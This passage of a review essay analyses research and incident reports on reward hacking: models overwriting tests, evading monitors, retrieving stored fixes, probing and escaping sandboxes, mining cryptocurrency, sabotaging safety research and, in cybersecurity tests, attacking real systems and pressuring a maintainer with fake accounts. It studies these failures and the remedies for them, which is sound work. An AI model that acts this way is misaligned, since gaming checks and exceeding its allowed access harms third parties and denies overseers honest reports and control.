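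The order of discovery makes this less certain. The first loophole strategy that training found in each setting already matched 44% of the fixes on average, compared with 32% for iterated prompting. Training's first strategies, written before the search had produced any patches, account for nearly three-quarters of its final recall and about two-thirds of its lead over iterated prompting. Both methods start from the same model, so weight updates can't explain that early lead unless training took several rounds to find its first strategy.

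Each strategy is a whole plan, so one strategy can match many fixes. In a setting about airline tickets, one plan combined so many ways of paying less than the airline intended that it matched nine of the ten fixes. So a recall of 61% doesn't mean the search moved through most of the known loopholes one after another as patches closed them.

Reinforcement learning came a close second on the Synthetic set and third on the Fictional set, well behind the single batch. Liu and colleagues point out that the weaknesses in these settings cluster around planted loopholes, so a search that has found those has little left to find. That is plausible, and it also means that recall doesn't count what a search finds after a patch has closed the planted loophole. About a third of the distinct strategies that training produced in these two sets matched no planted loophole, compared with 13% in the Historical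 set. Liu and colleagues count the unmatched strategies as novel loopholes, but some may not exploit anything.

Memory may also explain the better Historical result. In a setting on drug patents, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has only proposed to close. It might have followed this order because a search finds the most profitable loopholes first, as regulators tend to, or because it had read about the history of drug patents and began with the best-known abuses. But models trained only on the Historical settings did better on the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly, which is evidence against memory being the whole explanation. The difference was more than 15 percentage points, although this compares the best of several saved versions of the model.

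### Penalties and other defenses

The scoring rubrics subtract points for bad outcomes, for example 100 points if a platform suspends the user's account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely reduced the share of fixes that training eventually matched.

A strategy that follows the letter of the rules may never trigger a penalty, however large the penalty is. Large penalties also have less effect in this experiment because the reward depends only on how a strategy ranks against the others. Suppose a strategy gains 120 points and loses 100, for a score of 20, while every other strategy scores at least 30. If its penalties were 20 times as large, it would score −1,880, but its reward wouldn't change because it was already last. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties on bad outcomes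 miss exploits that comply with the rules, but weaker evidence about penalties in systems that train on the score itself.

Lowering the sampling temperature was the strongest defense applied during training. It cut recall from 0.70 to 0.57 in three high-stakes settings. That is only about four fixes out of 30, but recall never fell as the temperature rose, and it reached 0.80 at the highest temperature. Rewarding randomness, holding the model close to its original behavior and periodically resetting its newly trained weights all left recall between 0.63 and 0.73, and the differences from 0.70 could easily be noise.

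The model's own safety training didn't help much either. It often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to maximize a score. When Liu and colleagues later asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

### One hundred rounds of patches

The longest runs give the most direct evidence about rerouting. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five Historical settings. Scores leveled off early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing. It reached 65 for airline tickets, 64 for drug patents, 46 for government purchasing, 32 for credit cards and 12 for a basketball league's salary cap.

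Later strategies often kept the same mechanism and described it in more compliant language, as happened after each new patch in the drug patent and credit card settings. The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts this resemblance. A language model wrote the patches, and many of them addressed only a strategy's visible wording or the way it earned points, which partly explains why the mechanism survived. A regulator who understood the mechanism might have needed far fewer patches.

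The count also grows partly because of the design. Each loophole is patched once it is found, and a strategy that violates a patch earns no reward. To keep exploiting loopholes for reward, the search has to find a new one or a new form of an old one, and each success adds to the count.

There are signs that patching was starting to work. In the credit card and airline settings, no later loophole scored as high as the best one from the first two rounds. In the last round, no strategy passed the checks in four of the five settings, and only about one in six did in the fifth. One round of six strategies is a small sample, but it suggests that a long list of imperfect patches can eventually make exploits rarer and lower-scoring. SocioHack has no score for honest play in each setting, so we can't tell whether the remaining strategies still outscored it.

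Because language models also act as both simulator and judge, training might have found errors in the simulator instead of loopholes in the rules. People who checked 64 strategies accepted the simulator's reading of the actions in 89.8% of their judgments. Liu and colleagues also asked the strategy-writing model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the model wasn't gaming the simulator. But training reinforces whatever scored well, so it can exploit a simulator's mistakes even if the model can't predict the scores. The high match with real fixes is better evidence that most of what training found concerns the rules.

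Four other open models trained in the same way matched between 46% and 52% of the historical fixes, so the result isn't limited to one model. Without results for those four models before training, it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

### Hacking that comes back without a patch

A search can also abandon an exploit and later return to it without anyone having closed a loophole. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models also had permission to overwrite the tests, though the prompt never suggested doing so.

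Training went through three phases in all five runs of each model. For about the first 10 steps, the models often tried to replace the tests but usually failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the replacements. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted the tasks without cheating but rarely succeeded. After that they went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that accepted any program, and this soon dominated training.

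A successful hack and a correct solution both earn a reward of 3.5, so training favors whichever succeeds more often. If honest programs pass 10% of the time, they earn 0.8 on average. A hack that works 5% of the time averages 0.65, but one that works half the time averages 2.

Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how much reward the models could earn by solving problems honestly. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to it. They then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. Lower limits made both models return to hacking sooner.

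The experiment only partly fits the rerouting claim, because the models' own mistakes made the first route fail and the second route was the same idea carried out better. It is stronger evidence for another part of the argument, that a search does not use unwanted plans when the intended one earns enough reward.

### A change to the training signal

Wu and Tang also tried to reduce the reward for hacking without writing a rule for each hack. They recorded a model's internal activity on 60 pairs of sentences, none of them about programming. In each pair, one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the differences in activity between the paired sentences to find a direction associated with shortcuts. During training, they gave each program a score z, which measured how far the model's activity for that program pointed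 in this direction compared with other attempts at the same problem.

In the more successful version of the method, programs with z above zero have their reward r changed to

r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))).

At α = 1, a hack with z = 1 that earns 3.5 before the penalty still earns about 0.94 after it, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails its tests. At α = 2, the bracket is negative for every z above zero, and the same hack earns about −1.6. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, and raising it further made little difference. This pattern is consistent with a penalty working only once it is large enough to act as a ban.

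Wu and Tang then applied the method to two newer models but did not repeat the study of the three phases. The hack rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. When evaluated without access to the tests, Qwen3-4B solved 20.1% of problems instead of 11.5%, and Qwen3-8B solved 24.5% instead of 14.0%.

At α = 2, an honest program with an above-average z also loses its whole reward, which could have harmed learning. But the method did little harm in training without the flaw, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

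Fixing the flaw worked even better. Phi-4-mini hacked 2.5% of the time when it had no access to the tests during training and gained it only afterward. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is usually simpler. Their method is more interesting for flaws that designers haven't found, because designers don't yet know what to restrict.

### Penalizing or discarding hacks

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark published on LessWrong, compared several remedies for a similar flaw. Its models, copies of Qwen3-4B, could replace the function that graded their programs. Without a remedy, they learned to do this within about 100 training steps and then hacked on 79% of test problems, while the original model almost never did.

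A monitor flagged suspected hacks, and training either discarded the flagged answers or subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about zero. Discarding hacks left the hacking rate at 0.9%, but attempts to replace the grading function continued to grow.

The definition of a hack may explain this. The monitor flagged an answer only if the program was wrong and passed because of the replaced function. A correct program that came with a replacement function kept its full reward, so training could still reinforce replacing the function in the closest form that the monitor allowed. This is a small example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The penalty targeted the same answers but prevented this behavior.

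Each remedy was tested in only three runs, and a larger study had less encouraging results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long. Most runs still ended in hacking under simple penalties from realistic monitors. Models learned to produce hacks that the monitors missed, and simulated monitors with random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy. The experiments with safety filters on robots had not found learning systems searching for gaps in this way.

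Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and the penalty is 3. A hack earns 3.5 the one time in ten it escapes detection and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. If the model solves a share p of problems honestly, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 3p, minus 0.3 for false alarms. Wong and colleagues give the case of p = 0.35, where honesty earns 1.25. The break-even point is p = 0.2, which was also the model's success rate on their standard problems before training. On harder problems, where p is below 0.2, hacking would earn more than honesty under the same monitor.

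Problem difficulty affected hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of those on an easier set did, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set changed little. An unmonitored hack earns the full reward of 3.5 however easy the problems are, so the easier set can't have made hacking less rewarding than solving the problems honestly. It probably made hacking harder to discover, because frequent correct answers earned rewards before the model found the flaw.

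Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive monitors with other changes, such as more capable judges and easier problems. In two other tasks, some of these combinations reduced hacking to the level seen in models trained without the flaw. The researchers still recommend fixing the training task where possible, because no remedy eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

### Exploits that training never showed

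After a patch, a search can move to a new exploit only if the model can find one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested this with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a grader with one known weakness, and the problem description hinted at that weakness.

The researchers, from a nonprofit AI lab, first tried reinforcement learning on models from the Qwen 3 family. In many variations, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were asked to in the prompt. In the other studies, by contrast, hacking became the dominant behavior within 100 steps.

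They then trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. If models differ this way in reinforcement learning too, a patch that stops one model from exploiting might only lead another to a different exploit.

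In a follow-up with GPT-OSS 20B, EleutherAI saved copies of the model throughout training and tested them on exploit types left out of the training examples. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first copy to 61% at the last, and simpler exploits tended to appear first. At an early stage, the model's written reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 successful exploits (63%), and these exploits seemed accidental. Later, the share without such words fell to about 17% of 192 exploits.

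A model can thus first produce an exploit as a by-product of an ordinary attempt and later reason about it explicitly. But both studies trained models on examples of exploits, so they show what a model can generalize to, not how often reward alone would produce the same behavior.

### Allowing the hack instead of closing it

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), Anthropic researchers trained models in programming environments that came from the company's own production training and had known exploits. The models learned about the exploits either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents added to earlier training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to hack also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

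This spread differs from rerouting, in which a search moves to another behavior that earns reward. Sabotaging safety research earned no reward in the programming tasks, so something about learning to hack seems to have changed how the models behaved elsewhere.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, which left the loophole open. The researchers changed the training prompt to describe hacking as acceptable in that exercise. The models still hacked, but the wider misbehavior didn't follow. A likely reason is that the models were no longer being rewarded for breaking a rule, so they learned only the hack and nothing general about breaking rules.

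Jose and Stastny found the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest program would normally fail. Models that learned to hack scored higher on evaluations of misaligned behavior, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. Models trained with the reframed prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

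Before training, the researchers also tried to teach the model the same message with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then described hacking favorably and maintained that view in debate, but its agreement was evidently a poor predictor of the effects of later training. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents or the reframed prompt.

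Golechha, Black and Bloom got weaker results in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which trained four open models. In one condition, the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but the exploits were still rewarded, and all four models learned to use them in most runs. Wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In the four most misaligned runs of that condition, between 4% and 27% of responses were misaligned on a test that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, but the average over all the tests was only 4% to 6%. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that misbehavior was too rare, and the error bars too wide, to say much about whether reframing helped.

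Reframing may also reduce hacking itself after the special prompt is removed, but the evidence is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training with such a prompt, but almost never once it was removed. *Steering RL Training* found only partial protection. Some runs rarely hacked in later tests, while others hacked almost every time, and the prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

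## Reports from production training runs and deployed agents

AI companies train their commercial models on far more tasks than most academic experiments use, and they sometimes publish what went wrong. Like case reports in medicine and the anecdotes from digital evolution, these accounts can show that something happens but usually not how often, and they cover only problems that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Most also lack a comparison run that could show whether training was the cause.

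### Answers left in the training environment

Companies often train coding agents on bugs that people have already fixed in public software. The agent gets the old version of the program and a description of the bug, and it earns a reward if its changes pass hidden tests. The original fix may still be in the project's version history or online. An agent that copies it earns the same reward as one that works out the fix itself.

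The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding model tried to prevent this. Before training, they removed the later history and the links to the online project. In the later stages of training, the agent began trying to reconnect its copy to the online project or download the history again. Agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the developers didn't want to cut it off completely. They blocked actions that appeared to contact an online code repository and told the agent what was prohibited. After inspecting records of the agent's work by hand, they concluded that they had "effectively eliminated" the behavior.

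This is one of the clearest examples of rerouting outside an experiment. After the first patch closed one way to the stored answer, training led to similar ways of reaching it. The example is also good evidence that a well-aimed block can work, because the second patch blocked the connection to the repository that the new attempts shared. The reward probably helped too, since a blocked attempt used up turns without bringing the agent closer to passing the tests. In training with the block, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the developers attribute to a new ability to work on long tasks.

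The Qwen Team didn't report how many attempts occurred before or after the block. They plotted benchmark scores with and without it, but scores don't measure how often an agent looked for answers. Manual inspection could also miss an attempt that looked different from earlier ones, and a search might well produce such an attempt next.

In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence of events that did more damage. DSec runs DeepSeek's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the company trains and tests its agents. Some agents searched the system's files and logs for leftover answers, and some tried to forge messages that looked like user requests. After engineers restricted access to the files and message channels, one agent tried to read protected contents indirectly through another file. The attempt corrupted the file system and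 forced it to shut down.

The agent was still trying to get protected information, so the new route was similar to the old ones. But this was one agent, and a single unit of DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so something that happens in one sandbox in a million happens about three times a day. To show that training had shifted toward the new route, the engineers would need to show that such attempts became more common after they added the controls, and they give no rates.

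The same paper describes damage from ordinary mistakes. One agent crashed its machine with an overly broad file search. Another was supposed to send attack code to a separate target but ran it on its own machine. Someone who saw only the crashes could not have told whether the agents had made mistakes or were searching for answers.

### Unrequested cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by Alibaba engineers on a coding agent called ROME, describes an incident that began when the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. The traffic returned at irregular intervals over several runs, so they checked their training logs and found that it coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an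 outside machine, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. The team also found that the agent had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

No one had prompted any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. The engineers call the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the behaviors helped achieve something else, but the engineers don't identify what. Mining took computing power away from training, and it is hard to see how it would have helped an agent pass its tests.

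The agent may instead have reproduced something from its earlier training data or followed instructions hidden in a task's files. The team could have narrowed down these explanations by running the same tasks with the model from before reinforcement learning, but they report no such comparison and no count of episodes. The case shows that an agent with real tools can do dangerous things that nobody asked for. It is weak evidence that reward produced the behavior, and weak evidence for rerouting because nobody had closed an earlier route.

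A behavior that has no effect on the reward won't appear in the reward curves that engineers watch during training, so they have to look for such problems elsewhere. In this case, the first sign came from the firewall.

### Failures that never counted

The reward explains much more of the model's behavior in a case from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer edits files and runs programs through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

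Training can make a behavior more common without ever scoring it. Suppose that on some hard task the model makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken call, which isn't scored, 10% of the time. Most proper attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. If their share falls to 80%, the share of broken calls rises to 20%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Both habits avoided a bad score by avoiding what Cursor scored. This similarity fits the rerouting claim, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the second habit appeared after they fixed the first.

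Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, report the kind of comparison that Cursor's account lacks. They trained a small model repeatedly on the same 160 programming tasks. In one version, the software around the model helped it recover from malformed tool calls, and the model could still earn the full reward. Training collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. In a second version, malformed calls earned nothing. The model's success rate reached about 74.5%, but training began to collapse at the 42nd pass, again with formatting problems.

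The second rule checked each call only after another program had converted the model's text into a standard form and silently repaired some errors, so it missed them. When the team checked the original text as well, training no longer collapsed, and the success rate peaked at 87.3%. This looks like a small case of rerouting, in which malformed output persisted in a form that the earlier check couldn't detect. The team later corrected several engineering faults in how they ran the model, and success rose to about 96%, so the reward rule was only part of the problem.

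They also examined 17,861 tasks that had passed a standard check and found that, in 30% of them, a plausible but wrong solution still earned the full reward.

### Copying the known fix

Cursor has also measured how often a finished model copies answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. A second model read each attempt, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the project's stored history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

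When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points. The model could therefore probably have solved most of the problems for which it copied fixes. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of useful documentation.

Cursor repeated the comparison on a second set, SWE-bench Multilingual. The table gives some of the results, with each model's effort setting in brackets.

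| Model | Score, open environment | Score, sealed environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The difference tended to grow with effort. For Opus 4.8 it was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. For GPT-5.5 it rose from 1.1 to 3.4 points. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that works longer has more chances to come across an answer. Opus 4.6 was an exception, with almost no gap at either setting tested.

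Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more. Cursor similarly reports unexpected reward hacking as Composer 2.5 became more adept during training. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating when it compared models from several developers on one of its own evaluations. It attributes the differences in attempted cheating largely to how each developer trained its models. Cursor also saw more hacking attempts when it prompted the model to keep working without stopping.

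Unlike the audit, where answers were available, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do without them. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, with three runs per task. The sandbox had no internet access and no trace of later versions of the code. The agents could read the code and propose a solution, but they couldn't change or test anything.

Nearly every model still looked for the answer, and in 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made a suspicious search. Some agents looked for later versions in the project's history. Others searched the underlying storage for deleted versions or the rest of the disk for a newer copy. Models tended to make more of these searches on harder tasks.

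On one task, a DeepSeek model inferred that it might be in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored nearby. It searched the history, the deleted versions, the network and the wider disk, found nothing, and then wrote its own plan. The model switched routes within a single attempt, with no training in between. As the earlier argument about bans would predict, it turned to the intended work once every shortcut was closed, because that was the best option left.

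Gui argues that models learned to search this way in training environments that leaked answers. The Qwen case makes this plausible, and all the models in his study used the same tools and instructions. But he had no version of any model trained only in sealed environments, so he couldn't test the explanation directly. Programmers also often look for existing solutions, and models may have learned to do so from them. He chose tasks hard enough to provoke hacking, so his rates don't describe ordinary work. The models also couldn't test their solutions, which may have made searching more likely than usual.

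The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which triggered a warning on only one task. Gui considers its search there legitimate and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model found fixes online in more than half of its attempts. The two studies used different tasks and tools, and only one gave the model open web access, so either result alone would be misleading.

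### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving seven runs and four Claude models. Each model had to find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

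In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. An internal research model lost access to its assigned target and broke into neighboring systems until it recognized a real company and stopped.

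AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately enabled. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm. AISI's technical paper, as quoted on Willison's weblog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 attempts at two challenges.

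These reports include the number of transcripts or runs examined, but the incident rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing the seven runs by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents there, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The rate appears to depend heavily on the model, the task and how easily the model can get online.

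### Pressure, misreading or recklessness

The models weren't learning during these tests, so no training process was selecting their actions by score. Earlier training could have made them persistent, but the tests can directly show only how a trained model behaves when it can't complete its task by permitted means.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes that a configuration mistake left its challenges with no apparent solution, and that this "pushed" the models toward more transgressive methods. The research model's target shut down automatically partway through the model's run. Anthropic replayed that run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model now quit within four turns every time when the replay started where the target disappeared, and within ten turns 40% of the time when it started later, at a point where the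 model was debating whether the internet was real. The lack of an acceptable way to give up therefore probably contributed to the attack.

When the replay contained only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the research model never attacked the real targets and always searched for simulated ones instead. After a message explicitly stated that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original way of publishing the package, but in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated place to publish it. These results resemble rerouting, although attacking a target that was actually simulated would have been allowed.

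Models also misread their surroundings. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly identified evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Anthropic later decided it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much.

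Misreading can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, which is better described as reckless than confused. Correcting the misreading often changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as it had before. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report the same mismatch in simulated versions of AISI's test. The model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

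Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it hardly checked. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The original instructions in the four incidents never specified which systems the models could attack.

Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, which helped, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule given once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end, at least on this model.

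It is still uncertain whether reward caused the behavior. Anthropic found examples of similarly biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the tasks directly rewarding it. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behavior reduced it. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.
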